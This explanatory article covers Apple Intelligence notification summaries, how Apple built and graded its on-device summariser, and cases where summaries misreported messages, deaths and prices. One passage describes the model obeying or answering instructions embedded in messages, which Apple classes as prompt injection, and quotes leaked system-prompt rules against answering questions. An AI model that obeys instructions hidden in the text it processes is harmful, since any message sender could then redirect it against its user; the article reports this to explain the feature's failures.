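# AI notification summaries that misreport messages and email

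## What a notification summary is

Someone wrote in a text message that their personal trainer had "killed" them. The iPhone that received it summarized the message as "Trainer allegedly killed, need to go to the hospital." The summary presented a figure of speech as a real death and made the trainer the victim. TechSpot reprinted the example from the technology site CNET.

A notification summary is a short text, written by a language model, that a phone shows in place of the text of one or more notifications. Notifications are the alerts that apps put on the screen when a message, an email or a piece of news arrives. A language model is a program that produces text word by word, having learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A summary's source text is the message, email or alert it summarizes. Most of the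 errors on public record come from Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features of the iPhone, iPad and Mac.

Notification summaries are meant to help people decide whether an alert is worth stopping for. In 9to5Mac's *Notifications in iOS 18.1 could be the first killer Apple Intelligence feature*, Ryan Christoffel, who had used the summaries since the summer test versions, wrote that every alert forces this decision on him and that a line with the gist makes it easier. He also liked that he no longer had to open the app unless something was truly important. However, someone who trusts a wrong summary may not open the message and discover the mistake.

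### What appears on the screen

In iOS 18.1, the version of the iPhone's operating system that introduced summaries, the phone still showed short texts in the sender's own words but summarised somewhat longer ones, according to 9to5Mac. The phone also summarises stacks, which are groups of unread notifications from one app or conversation. In *New features available with iOS 18* (2024), Apple promised "a glanceable summary on top" of each stack. In its iPad guide, Apple says only that it summarises "long or stacked notifications" and does not specify a minimum length.

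Apple marks each summary with a small icon and, since iOS 18.3 in early 2025, with italics. The original text stays on the phone, and tapping the summary expands it to show the full text, as Apple explains in *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad*.

Summaries usually appear on the lock screen. iDownloadBlog noted in *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* that a long text can also arrive as a summarised banner on an unlocked phone. Summaries appear on the Apple Watch too. The Messages app shows a summary of the unread messages under each conversation in its list, and the Mail inbox shows a summary in place of the first few lines of each email. The phone can also read notification summaries aloud through AirPods or a car's speakers, where the icon doesn't help the listener.

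The lock screen summary of an email and the inbox summary may be based on different text. 9to5Mac pointed out that the notification summary uses only the text in the notification, while the Mail app's summary uses the whole email and tends to be more accurate. Notifications are often terse, so the model has little to work with. The model is also small. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) understood it to have about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and to run on the phone itself.

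During testing, Apple put the warning "Summary accuracy may vary based on content" on the settings screen, as MacRumors reported in *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024). Apple's support page also advises users to check important information for accuracy. To do so, they have to tap and read the original, a step the summary was supposed to save them.

### The preview it replaced

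Older phone previews showed the beginning of a message and cut off the rest. Suppose a neighbour writes, "Hi, hope you had a lovely weekend and the cousins got home safely. Just to say there's water coming through your kitchen ceiling." A preview with room for only the first sentence would leave out the leak, which a good summary would mention.

The old preview contained only the sender's words. It could omit the point of a message, or mislead if it was cut off in the wrong place, but it could not include something nobody had written, and readers could see that the text was incomplete. A summary looks complete, and readers can't tell from it which words came from the sender and which the model supplied.

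Christoffel thought the trade was well worth it because the old excerpts of emails and longer messages were "often entirely useless" to him. In *AI Summaries*, the designer Louie Mantia (2025) took the opposite view, mainly about news. He argued that a headline is already a short version of an article, and that shortening it removes context the publisher thought necessary. If Apple wants to fit a stack of news alerts into three lines, it could show three cut-off headlines instead of three summarised ones joined by semicolons.

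These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A summary of a rambling message can help the reader a lot, because the main point may be anywhere in it. Summarizing a ten-word headline saves the reader almost no time, so even a low error rate outweighs the benefit.

Early users disagreed about how often the summaries were wrong. In August 2024, a MacRumors commenter described an 11-message group chat condensed into one short, completely accurate sentence. John-Anthony Disotto, quoted in TechRadar's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification summaries*, said the summaries failed seven times out of ten. A writer at iDownloadBlog found most of them inaccurate and always tapped through to the originals. These are impressions, probably influenced by the kinds of messages each person gets, and they don't establish an error rate.

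### Announcement and release

Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence on 10 June, with notification summaries among its many features. Apple's example was a busy group chat. Early betas (test versions) summarised only alerts from Apple's Mail and Messages apps. At the end of August, the third beta of iOS 18.1 extended the feature to every app on the phone, including news apps, whose alerts later produced the most publicised errors.

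Apple released notification summaries to the public with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024 (Apple, 2024). They ran on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, the iPhone 16 models, and iPads and Macs with sufficiently recent chips. At first they worked only in US English, but they were available in most regions, so a user in London could get them by setting the phone's language to US English.

Apple released iOS 18.2 in the second week of December. MacRumors, in *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*, called this a global rollout, which slightly overstates its reach. Apple had scheduled support that month for Australian, Canadian, Irish, New Zealand, South African and British English. A phone set to British English could now summarise British news alerts, and within days the BBC had complained to Apple about a false summary.

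Apple suspended notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 but kept them for other apps. It still lists them as a feature of iOS 27, the 2026 version. Google later added summaries to its Pixel phones, and WhatsApp added its own for unread chats.

### Whether users opted in

Apple and MacRumors gave different accounts of whether users had to turn the summaries on. In January 2025, responding to the BBC's complaints, Apple called the summaries "optional" and said they were for "users who choose to opt in", in a statement that Engadget printed in *Apple will more clearly label Apple Intelligence notification summaries soon*. A few weeks earlier, MacRumors had reported that the feature was "enabled by default".

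In iOS 18.1 and 18.2, users had to turn on Apple Intelligence as a whole before they could get notification summaries; updating the phone was not enough. Apple lists this requirement in its guide to the Messages app. TechRadar's *How to get Apple Intelligence on iPhone, iPad, and Mac* told readers to find the switch in Settings and then join a waiting list.

For the lock screen, the phone then prompted users to choose which notifications to summarise. TechRadar lists the options as News & Entertainment, Communications & Social, All Other Apps, and None. Apple states that summaries appear automatically in the Messages conversation list once the user turns on Apple Intelligence. Anyone who preferred to see the latest message there had to switch summaries off in Settings.

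A writer for MobileSyrup mentioned having "left all of these on", which suggests that the phone had already selected every category before users chose. This would partly explain the phrase "by default", since a person who turned on Apple Intelligence for some other reason and tapped through the setup screens would have ended up with summaries for everything. But one writer's wording is weak evidence of what every user saw.

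Apple's statement was accurate, if flattering, for the software people had when the first false news alerts appeared. It became outdated later the same month, when Apple published release notes for iOS 18.3 with the words "Apple Intelligence will be enabled automatically during iPhone onboarding", meaning the phone's initial setup. 9to5Mac concluded in *iOS 18.3 automatically enables Apple Intelligence for users, requires opt-out to disable* that an opt-in had become an opt-out. Apple's wording leaves it unclear whether people whose phones switched on Apple Intelligence automatically still got to choose categories of notifications. News and entertainment apps were an exception. In the notes, which MacRumors reproduced in *Here Are Apple's Full Release Notes for iOS 18.3* (2025), Apple wrote that "users who opt-in" would see those summaries again once the feature returned.

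All of these switches are on the recipient's phone. The person who sends the message has no part in the decision.

### Kinds of error

A faithful summary states only what the source text supports. Suppose a friend writes, "Ana doesn't think the car is safe, so I'm taking the train to Leeds. Thrilled, obviously." A faithful summary might read, "Taking the train to Leeds because Ana doubts the car is safe; not pleased." A summary of this message can go wrong in at least four ways.

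- An unsupported detail is something that the summary states and the source text does not: "Car broke down; taking the train to Leeds."
- Misattribution assigns a statement, act or event to the wrong person: "Ana is taking the train to Leeds."
- An omission error leaves out a word or fact whose absence changes the meaning: "Ana thinks the car is safe; taking the train to Leeds."
- Lost tone means that the sender's attitude has gone missing, whether it was irony, affection or a joke: "Thrilled to be taking the train to Leeds."

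Every summary leaves something out by design, and dropping the reason for the train journey would be harmless if the reader only needed to know when to expect a guest. An omission becomes an error when it changes the message's meaning. Lost tone is harder to judge, because a summary can keep every fact and still make a kind message sound cold, and readers may disagree about whether that makes it wrong.

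One line can contain several errors. The summary about the trainer took "killed" literally and applied it to the wrong person.

A notification summary is faithful if it matches the source text, even when the source text is false. For example, if a scammer writes that a bank account will close tonight, "Bank account closes tonight" is a faithful summary.

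## How Apple's summariser was built and how it scored in Apple's own tests

In July 2024, three months before the public release, Apple described how it built the summariser in a technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, and in a shorter overview on its research site. In Apple's own published tests, human graders rated about one message summary in six as poor.

### A model small enough for a phone

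The summariser runs on the phone, so the text of a private message does not have to go to a server. Apple kept the model small because a phone has far less memory than a server and has to run the user's other apps at the same time. The model has about 2.7 billion parameters, which Apple rounds up to three billion.

Apple made this on-device model by training a model of 6.4 billion parameters, removing part of its internal structure, and training what was left on 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In that last step, the smaller model mostly learned to match a larger model's predictions of the next token, a method called distillation. Apple found that distillation raised the model's scores by about 5% on a test of general knowledge and about 3% on a test of school mathematics.

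At the usual 16 bits for each parameter, or weight, the model would still take up about 5.5 gigabytes, which was too big. For most of the model, Apple rounded each weight to the closest of 16 values in a lookup table, so the phone stores only the value's position in the table, which takes 4 bits. Some layers use only four values, which takes 2 bits per weight. The average came to 3.7 bits per weight, or roughly 1.3 gigabytes for the whole model.

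Rounding causes what Apple calls "a moderate level of quality loss". Apple corrects for this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the phone loads on top of the base model. Most adapters specialise the model for one task, and the phone swaps them for different features, but this one only restores accuracy. Apple trained it on about 10 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the amount used in the original training.

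Apple's two documents differ slightly on how well the adapter restores the accuracy lost to compression. In the overview, Apple (2024) wrote that the compressed model achieves "the same accuracy as the uncompressed models". The technical report claims only that the adapter brings the model "much closer" to the uncompressed version. Both claims are about the model in general, so they don't show whether compression makes summaries less accurate.

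Shrinking the model this way makes it faster. On an iPhone 15 Pro, it takes about 0.6 milliseconds to process each input token and then generates about 30 tokens per second. At those speeds, it could process a 200-token message and generate a ten-word summary in well under a second, which is fast enough to summarise alerts as they arrive.

### Training the model to write summaries

The on-device model could already summarise text reasonably well. However, Apple's designers had written specifications for how summaries of emails, messages and notifications should look, and the model didn't follow them strictly enough. Apple therefore trained a summarisation adapter, using the repair adapter as its starting point. The training had five steps:

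1. Apple collected sample emails, messages and notifications from public datasets, outside suppliers and its own staff. It removed identifying details from the suppliers' and internal samples, and it states that it does not train its models on users' private data.
2. Apple's larger server model wrote summaries of these samples.
3. Rule-based filters removed summaries with the wrong length, format, point of view or voice.
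4. Other models checked what simple rules could not, including entailment, which means whether the source text implies the summary.
5. Apple trained the adapter on the summaries that were left, paired with their source texts.

Apple writes that the filters cut the data "by an order of magnitude", leaving about one summary in ten. It doesn't say how many failed for being untrue and how many for being too long or badly formatted.

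The entailment check is the filter most relevant to false summaries. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ana doesn't think the car is safe" entails "Ana has doubts about the car" but not "The car broke down." A good entailment filter should catch unsupported details and misattributions.

The check is much worse at catching omissions. If someone writes that they are taking the train to Leeds because their father is in hospital there, the summary "Taking the train to Leeds" passes because everything in it is true, even though it leaves out the reason for the trip.

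Figures of speech are also a problem. Read literally, the message "My boss is going to murder me" entails that the boss is planning a murder. A filter would reject a summary saying so only if the filter recognised the exaggeration. If the server model and the filter both missed it, the mistaken summary would go into the training data as a good example.

Apple also applied the filters only to the adapter's training examples, to improve them, so they don't check the summaries that users see. Apple uses what it calls guardrail models to screen the incoming text and the finished summaries for harmful content. A summary that moves a dinner from Tuesday to Thursday isn't harmful in that sense, so this screening isn't designed to catch it.

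Apple added training examples meant to keep the summariser from amplifying harmful or sensitive content, then tested it with inputs designed to provoke this. In the overview, Apple reports that the summariser "did not amplify sensitive content in over 99%" of these cases. That is a good result, but the test was narrow and did not measure how often the summariser got an ordinary message wrong.

### Answering a message instead of summarising it

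Apple discloses in the technical report that the on-device model was "prone to following instructions or answering questions" it found in the text instead of summarising them.

If someone's sister texts, "Did Mum's test results come back OK?", a faithful summary would be "Asks whether Mum's test results were OK." A model that answers the question might instead write "Mum's test results came back OK." The recipient would see what looks like good news from their sister, who was actually asking them for news. A model might also obey an instruction in a message instead of summarising it. If a dentist's reminder ends with "Reply YES to confirm", the model might write "YES" and leave out the appointment.

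This happens because a language model receives both the instruction to summarise and the message itself as text. Models also learn during training to answer questions and carry out requests, so a question inside a message looks a lot like the questions they learned to answer. To summarise the question, the model has to describe it rather than answer it.

Apple's server model didn't have this problem, and Apple used it to correct the smaller one. Apple searched for a large set of texts containing questions or instructions, had the server model summarise them, and added the results to the adapter's training data. Apple says this was meant to "mitigate" the issue, but doesn't report how often the smaller model answered questions before or after the fix.

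### The ten-word limit

Apple also told the model in plain English not to answer questions. The instruction was in a system folder of prompts in the first test version of macOS 15.1, which Apple released to developers on 29 July 2024. A prompt is the written instruction that a model receives along with the text it has to work on. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, credited the find to a Reddit user called devanxd2000.

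AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* quotes the prompt for messages, which describes the model as an expert at summarising messages and tells it not to answer any questions in them. The prompt also includes the line "You prefer to use clauses instead of complete sentences" and sets a "10 word limit". Other summary prompts allowed 20 words or three sentences. Heise online's *AI: File discoveries allow insight into Apple Intelligence prompts* reports that email summaries were limited to three sentences and fewer than 60 words. Android Authority also noted an instruction not to answer questions when summarising emails.

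For notifications and stacks, the instructions were to include names of people, places and dates, and the topic that the notifications had in common. This makes sense for a stack of messages about one dinner, but a stack of unrelated alerts may have no common topic, and a model told to find one could make false connections between them.

The prompts are probably genuine, because AppleInsider had obtained them from people familiar with the project before Apple announced the feature, and they later appeared in Apple's software. But they come from an early test version for the Mac, and Apple could have changed them before the October release.

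Most of the attention at the time went to a different line, "Do not hallucinate," which tells the model not to present invented information as fact. MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) shows that this line belongs to a prompt for drafting email replies. The message-summary prompt that AppleInsider printed doesn't include it. The omission may not matter much, because a model can't leave out invented statements if it can't tell which ones they are. heise online reported that some experts doubted whether a model could reliably follow such an instruction.

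The prompts also confused people about how the summariser worked. Willison had assumed that adapters handled tasks like summarising, but decided he was wrong when he saw the prompts. He then corrected himself, noting that an adapter can be tuned to work with a particular prompt, so Apple might be using both. Apple's technical report had confirmed the week before that the summariser used an adapter.

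Willison also thought the prompts looked vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside the text it processes. Apple classes the question-answering fault as prompt injection too. Anyone who can send a message could try to use it to instruct the summariser.

A ten-word limit makes mistakes more likely, even for a model that understands the message, because it leaves less room for small words such as "not", "might" and "says", which can reverse or weaken a claim. The preference for clauses is also risky, because a clause can leave out who did what. The summary about the personal trainer, "Trainer allegedly killed, need to go to the hospital", has nine words and no complete sentence. "Trainer killed" could be short for "the trainer killed me" or "the trainer was killed", and most people will read it the second way because headlines drop the same words.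 One example can't prove that the prompt caused the error, and neither the word limit nor the preference for clauses explains "allegedly". The limit also left plenty of room for a faithful summary, such as the four-word "Trainer's workout was exhausting".

### How Apple graded the summaries

Apple had people grade the summaries. The graders were full-time employees with degrees in writing-related subjects, and they had to pass training before they could take part. For each summary, they saw the designers' specification, the source text and the result. They then rated the summary "good", "neutral" or "poor" on five dimensions, which Apple defines in the technical report:

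- **Composition:** whether it is readable, including grammar, punctuation, spelling and brevity.
- **Comprehensiveness:** whether it captures the essential points and anything the user needs to do.
- **Groundedness:** whether it sticks to the source text, without details that are "exaggerated, inferred, inaccurate, or hallucinated".
- **Following instructions:** whether it meets the requirements for style and format.
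- **Harmfulness:** whether it contains harmful or unsafe content.

A summary counted as good overall only if it was good on all five criteria, and as poor if it was poor on any of them. All other summaries were neutral.

Unsupported details and misattributions fall under groundedness, and omissions mostly under comprehensiveness. None of the five ratings obviously covers lost tone, so a summary that makes a kind message sound cold could still score well on all of them. A grader might have marked it down if the specifications covered tone, but Apple hasn't published them.

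Apple used 750 summaries for each of the three kinds of text. The table gives the results for the on-device model with its summarisation adapter. The neutral figures are 100% minus the good and poor figures, and the last column is calculated from the poor rate.

| Kind of text | Good | Neutral | Poor | Chance of at least one poor summary in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 63.0% | 21.1% | 15.9% | 82% |
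| Notifications | 74.9% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 65% |
| Emails | 71.3% | 21.5% | 7.2% | 53% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one of ten summaries is poor. If 15.9% of message summaries are poor, each has an 84.1% chance of not being poor. The chance that none of the ten is poor is 0.841 to the tenth power, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one is poor is about 82%. With only four summaries, it is already about 50%. Someone who gets dozens of messages a day should expect several poor summaries daily, if these rates hold for their messages.

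This assumes that the summaries are independent, meaning that one poor summary doesn't make another more likely. That probably isn't true of real messages. A friend who writes in slang or leaves sentences unfinished might cause a run of poor summaries, while someone whose contacts write plainly gets very few.

Messages did worst. Apple doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a text message often makes sense only to someone who knows the sender and has read the rest of the conversation. An email usually has a subject line and full sentences, and its writer tends to explain what it is about.

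### Reading the poor rate

In Apple's tests, 15.9% of message summaries were rated poor, but a summary could get that rating for clumsy grammar or a breach of the format rules as well as for being false. Apple doesn't publish separate scores for the five dimensions, so the share rated poor for groundedness could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 15.9%.

The share of inaccurate summaries could also be higher than the poor rate, because the scale had a middle grade, "neutral", and Apple doesn't explain where it ended and "poor" began. A summary with a small exaggeration might have received a neutral rating for groundedness, which would put it among the 21.1% of message summaries that were neutral overall. The research group AI Forensics later independently tested how Apple's model fills gaps in a text.

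The scores also don't measure how serious a mistake was. A missing comma and a false report of a death could each count as one poor summary. In a feature that people use many times a day, a very rare but alarming error may matter more than a common, trivial one, and an average over 750 summaries is weak evidence about rare errors. If one summary in a thousand falsely reported a death, a sample of 750 would include no such error almost half the time.

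The test material is another reason for caution. Apple built its datasets to "simulate real user inputs", drawing on public, licensed and internal sources and covering different lengths, types of content, and both single items and stacks. This is a reasonable way to test a feature without reading customers' messages, but the scores would make the summariser look worse than it is if the datasets had more long or difficult texts than people receive, and better if they had fewer private jokes and half-finished thoughts. Chance matters less, since with 750 summaries it could shift the 15.9% by two or three points either way.

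Apple's graders also had little reason to be harsh about its product, although nothing in the results suggests they were lenient. They rated 15.9% of summaries poor, which is an unflattering figure for a company to publish about a feature it is about to release.

In the overview, Apple acknowledges that "summaries occasionally remove important nuance or other details in ways that are undesirable", but it gives no figure for how often this happens. The admission matters mainly because Apple made it months before putting summaries on people's lock screens.

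Apple compared its model with three rivals of similarly small size (Google's Gemma-7B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B). Apple's model did best on messages, where 18.3% to 35.3% of the rivals' summaries were poor, and on notifications, where 12.9% to 48.3% were. On emails, the strongest rival had almost the same share of good summaries as Apple's model (70.9%) and a lower share of poor ones (4.5%). It is therefore fair for Apple to claim only that its model was better "overall".

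Apple's lead over the rival models shows that its adapter worked, but not that its model invented less. The adapter was trained to meet Apple's specifications, and the rivals had no such training. Graders also marked summaries on whether they met those specifications, so a rival's summary could be accurate and still be rated "poor" for having the wrong format.

Apple's on-device model did much better in another of the company's tests, scoring 9.1 when a larger language model, GPT-4 Turbo, marked general summarising tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. Apple notes that the model ran without its summarisation adapter, so the result doesn't describe the feature on the phone. The gap between the two tests is a good reason to trust the human grading more. Two of the three rivals that did worse than Apple's model at summarising messages were also in the automated test, where Apple reports that its model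 was only "comparable or superior" to one of them.

### The 2025 and 2026 models

Apple has replaced the on-device model twice since then. The 2025 version again had about three billion parameters, but Apple (2025) compressed it further, to 2 bits per weight, and applied the compression during training so that the model could adapt to the lower precision. The model also added support for images and 15 languages. It scored about 4.6% lower than the uncompressed version on a mathematics test and 1.5% higher on a test of general knowledge.

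In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the follow-up to the 2024 technical report, Apple tells app developers that each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so they have to train a new one for each new version. The same presumably applies to Apple's own summarisation adapter. The 2024 scores therefore apply to the summariser that Apple launched, and a newer one could be better or worse. Apple's 2025 example of how it tested individual features was one that turns a photographed flyer into a calendar event, rather than summarisation.

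In June 2026, Apple announced a third generation of models, five in all, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The two companies had signed an agreement in January that let Apple build on Google's Gemini models. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026), Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, described the new models as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Apple had also used distillation in 2024, but this time it drew on another company's technology.

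Two of the five models run on the device. AFM 3 Core has three billion parameters, like its predecessors, and works on every device that supports Apple Intelligence. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only one to four billion at a time, keeping the rest in the phone's storage. Punto Informatico's *Apple svela dettagli sui nuovi modelli on-device e cloud* (2026) explains that the Advanced model needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory and a recent chip. Apple doesn't specify in its announcement which model writes notification summaries. On older iPhones, any summary written on the phone has to come from AFM 3 Core.

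Apple's graders compared AFM 3 Core with the 2025 model on general text prompts. They preferred the new model's response on 45.6% of prompts, the old model's on 23.3%, and neither on about 31%. Their criteria included truthfulness, presentation and how well the model followed instructions.

This is real progress, and at least some of it probably carried over to summaries. But a preference score can't replace the 2024 figures, because it measures which of two responses is better, and the better one can still be wrong. For example, if both models misread a joke, the one with the better-written response wins.

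The June announcement includes results for the new synthetic voices and dictation, but none for summaries. Apple promised more evaluations in a technical report "later this summer". By 25 October 2026, Apple had released macOS 27 with the larger on-device model, but Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, still found that Apple's public explanation of that model fitted into three sentences. To learn more, he recorded his own Mac's disk reads, memory use and power use while the model ran.

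## Personal messages about breakups, deaths and plans

Apple's graders read each message before they judged its summary, but most of the evidence about personal messages from outside Apple consists of screenshots of summaries, usually posted without the original messages. The best-known screenshot dates from October 2024, a few weeks before the public release, and its summary got the basic facts right.

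### The breakup summary

Nick Spreen, an app developer in New York, was testing the beta of iOS 18.1 when his girlfriend broke up with him by text. Before he read her words, his iPhone showed him the summary "No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment." He posted a screenshot on X on 10 October, then added that it was real and had happened the day before, on his birthday. Disotto (2024), in *‘No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment’*, reported that the post had 3.8 million views. Shibu, in *'Unreal and Dystopian'*, put the figure at over four million and noted that Spreen had deleted the post.

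Spreen described the messages to the technology site Ars Technica, but other outlets that reported his remarks give only a paraphrase of the messages. According to Latin Times (2024), he gave the gist as "i can't believe you just did that, we're done, i want my stuff". Latin Times mentions a series of texts, while some other outlets mention only one. Spreen said the real messages were more personal than the summary, but he didn't dispute its facts in the remarks these outlets quote. TechSpot (2024) called the summary "truthful in this case".

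The summary got the outcome right. But if the paraphrase is close, it left out her opening reproach for something he had just done. It also replaced "We're done", the words she used to end the relationship, with "No longer in a relationship", which sounds like an entry on a form, and changed "stuff" to "belongings". The apartment isn't in the paraphrase. She may have mentioned it, or the model may have added it, and nobody can tell which without the original texts.

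These changes could affect how someone replies. A person who reads only the summary might suggest a time to collect the belongings. They wouldn't see "I can't believe you just did that", so they might not realize that the sender is angry and that an apology or an explanation might come first.

Davis (2024), in *Apple AI notification summaries exist; rarely useful, often hilarious*, compared such summaries to describing Cormac McCarthy's post-apocalyptic novel *The Road* as a story about a father and son who take a walk. The description is accurate but gives no idea of what the book is like.

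### Cruel, absurd or merciful

Spreen told Ars Technica that the summary added some distance, which "wasn't a bad thing", and compared it to a personal assistant who stays professional in an awful situation. But "more than anything", he said, it felt "unreal and dystopian".

People on X were divided in much the same way. PC Gamer's *The new iPhone's beta AI has been summarising breakup texts* quotes one user who found the summary "really nice" because it skipped to the information that mattered. Another user asked whether the people defending it had ever processed a human emotion. PC Gamer's writer said he would want to read a breakup text for himself. He expected a summary would only make him more anxious before he opened the message and prolong the dread.

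Someone who wants a moment to prepare before reading a painful message could reasonably welcome a flat summary, since they can open the full text when they feel ready. This gentleness was probably accidental. The leaked prompt for messages contains instructions to be brief and use clauses, but doesn't mention bad news. The same style would flatten good news too, and might reduce a sister's "I SAID YES!!! Call me the second you're up" to "Engaged; requests call."

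In *What's wrong with Apple Intelligence*, MacRumors forum member bk125 complained more broadly that the features seemed designed on the assumption that everyone wanted to exchange information faster. bk125 mostly texted friends and family, wanted to hear their tone and read their stories as they told them, and called the summaries "spoilers". A better model wouldn't solve this problem, because even a perfectly accurate summary would be a spoiler.

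ZME Science suggested that people might get used to summaries of intimate messages, as they got used to breakups by text, which many considered rude in the early 2000s. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who breaks up by text chooses both the medium and the words. Spreen's girlfriend chose to text him, but an AI wrote the ten-word summary that he read first.

### The missing subject

A reporter for *The Atlantic* received a summary that read "Obituary shared:" followed by a man's name, and thought the man had died. He was alive and had sent the message himself to say that a relative had died. This account comes from Techzim, a Zimbabwean technology site, which retold the story without the original message and replaced the man's name with a placeholder.

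The summary has no subject, so the reader has to work out who shared the obituary and who died. The only name in it is next to the word "obituary", and a name there is normally the dead person's. A five-word summary such as "Daniel shared a relative's obituary" (the name is invented) would have avoided the confusion.

The summary was true in one sense, since the person it named had shared an obituary. An entailment check like the one Apple used on its training data could easily miss this kind of error. The check would have to account for how someone glancing at a phone would understand the words, as well as whether they could be true.

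Techzim also lists a summary that read "Georgia governor dead from Hurricane Helene." The governor had said that 11 people in his state had died. As in the obituary case, the summary presented the person who reported a death as the one who had died, but this summary was simply false.

Both of the personal summaries fit the style that Apple's leaked prompt asked for, with clauses preferred to complete sentences. A clause without a subject often works well enough, because the phone shows the sender's name above the text and the reader assumes that the sender is the subject. Davis reports another breakup summary from the early betas: "Apology for subpar communication; life busy; not ready for a relationship." None of its three clauses mentions the sender, but a reader who assumes that all three are about the sender will probably be right. (At eleven words, it also exceeds the ten-word limit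 in the leaked prompt.)

The method fails when the clauses have different subjects, or when the message is about someone other than the sender. In Spreen's summary, the first clause applies to both people and the second only to her. Restoring the subject makes it clearer:

- **Original summary:** "No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment."
- **With the subject restored:** "She's left you and wants her belongings from the apartment."
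- **With the anger restored too:** "She's angry, says it's over and wants her stuff back."

All three versions have ten words. The original doesn't make clear who ended the relationship or whose belongings they are. The second makes both clear but still sounds legalistic. The third mentions her mood instead of the apartment, which is probably more useful because Spreen presumably knew where her things were.

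### A funeral, a flood and a used book

An iPhone user called stevejj was searching their inbox for details of a relative's funeral when they found that Apple Intelligence had summarised an email about the arrangements as "critically ill". "My relative hadn't undied," they wrote on Reddit, in a post that received over 2,100 upvotes, according to TechIssuesToday. They had reluctantly turned Apple Intelligence back on after an update, and said they would now turn it off for good.

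TechIssuesToday quotes two words of the summary and nothing from the email, so the cause is uncertain. The email may have mentioned that the relative had been critically ill before dying, in which case the model kept the earlier fact and dropped the later one. Or the email may not have mentioned a critical illness, and the model made it up. Unlike the *Atlantic* reporter, stevejj already knew the truth, so the summary didn't mislead them, but it still hurt them.

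A summary of a family group chat scared a TikTok user called Bhdben, who knew that a tree was growing into his family's septic tank. He woke up to "House flooded, water stopped draining, prevented further damage." He then read the texts from his father and brother and learned that the house hadn't flooded, because his father had caught the problem in time. Drayton describes these texts in *‘I’ve gotten some bizarre ones’* but doesn't quote them.

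The summary described a near miss as a disaster, and the phrase "further damage" implied that some damage had already happened. Bhdben then asked ChatGPT to summarise the same texts for a lock screen. It produced "House flooding situation averted; caught water issue in time", which he considered much better.

This is only one attempt, and ChatGPT runs on servers with much larger models than a phone can hold. But ChatGPT's version gets the main point right in nine words, so a ten-word limit doesn't explain Apple's mistake. Its second clause also has no subject, but the meaning is still clear. The most important word is "averted", and Apple's version has no equivalent.

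For one order confirmation, both the summary and the original email are public. One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025) shows a summary announcing that a $427 order had shipped, then the email, which was for a used book costing $4.27. The blog attributes the error to how the email displayed the price, which people understand easily. Shops often print the cents as small raised digits without a decimal point. If the phone removed that formatting before passing the text to the model, the model would have received "$427" and repeated it correctly. A better summariser would make the same mistake unless it flagged $427 as an implausible price for a used book.

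One Foot Tsunami also posted a receipt for two electric-bike rides. The email listed two amounts and their total, but the summary added three amounts and got the sum wrong. The model had probably mistaken the total for the price of a third ride.

### What the model can't see

Apple doesn't say in its guide to the Messages app whether the model receives older messages as well as unread ones. If the model receives only the unread ones, it has to interpret them without the earlier conversation, which the reader usually remembers.

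In the message to Spreen, for example, "I can't believe you just did that" makes sense only to someone who knows what "that" was. The model had no way to identify it unless the texts explained it, which may be why the summary left out the reproach. The model could still have written "upset about what you did", which Spreen would have understood because he knew what he had done.

Some summaries are useless without being wrong. Davis collected one that read "Movie bad; button on jacket in movie" and another about a film with troll brothers in which Tupac appears at the end. He wanted to know why the summary didn't name the film. The friends may have named it earlier, or in a picture, or left it out because they both knew which one they meant. A guessed title could easily have made the summary worse.

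Chen, Wang and their colleagues at universities in Taiwan and the United States built a summariser to study what people want from such a feature. *From Overwhelmed to Overview* (2025) reports that their Android app, by default, gave the model each current notification's app, time, title and content. The model didn't receive the conversation's history or any description of who the sender was to the user. The paper also cites earlier studies which found that people's relationship with a sender affects how much attention they pay to a notification. "Can you call me?" means something different from a hospital than from a colleague, but the model may have only a name to distinguish them.

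Chen and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used the app for at least a week. How much detail they wanted depended partly on how critical a notification seemed and on whether they could anticipate its content. A ten-word limit for every message doesn't allow for this. It suits the messages Disotto found the feature handled best, such as a partner's shopping list or a date and time to meet someone, but it suits a breakup text less well because such a text is usually both critical and unexpected.

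Apple could give the model more of the conversation. At the speed Apple reported for the iPhone 15 Pro, 2,000 tokens of earlier messages would take about 1.2 seconds to process. That delay would be manageable for one message, but the processing would add up over a day and use more battery. The extra context would probably help with the unnamed films, but it would help less when the missing information came from a phone call or an argument in person, because the message history wouldn't include it.

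Reading older messages also can't fully replace knowing someone. PC Gamer's writer pointed out that couples develop phrases and in-jokes over the years. According to the AI Incident Database, Apple's summariser turned a message about a hike into a suicide attempt, but a friend would have known how to take the message.

### Why screenshots can't show how common errors are

People post summaries because they are funny or upsetting, and rarely post accurate, ordinary ones such as "Dinner at 7, bring wine". News sites then choose the most striking examples from those already shared. MacRumors' *iOS Notification Summaries Lost in Translation* credits its pictures to r/AppleIntelligenceFail, a Reddit forum named for Apple Intelligence's failures.

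Someone who sees ten absurd message summaries on social media can't tell from them how common such summaries are. Suppose a million people each receive 20 message summaries a day. If one in 100,000 is absurd enough to share, there are 200 of these a day. If one in 1,000 is, there are 20,000. Either rate could produce the ten that person saw.

A screenshot doesn't need many views to become a news story either. Bhdben's video had 1,392 when the Daily Dot wrote about it.

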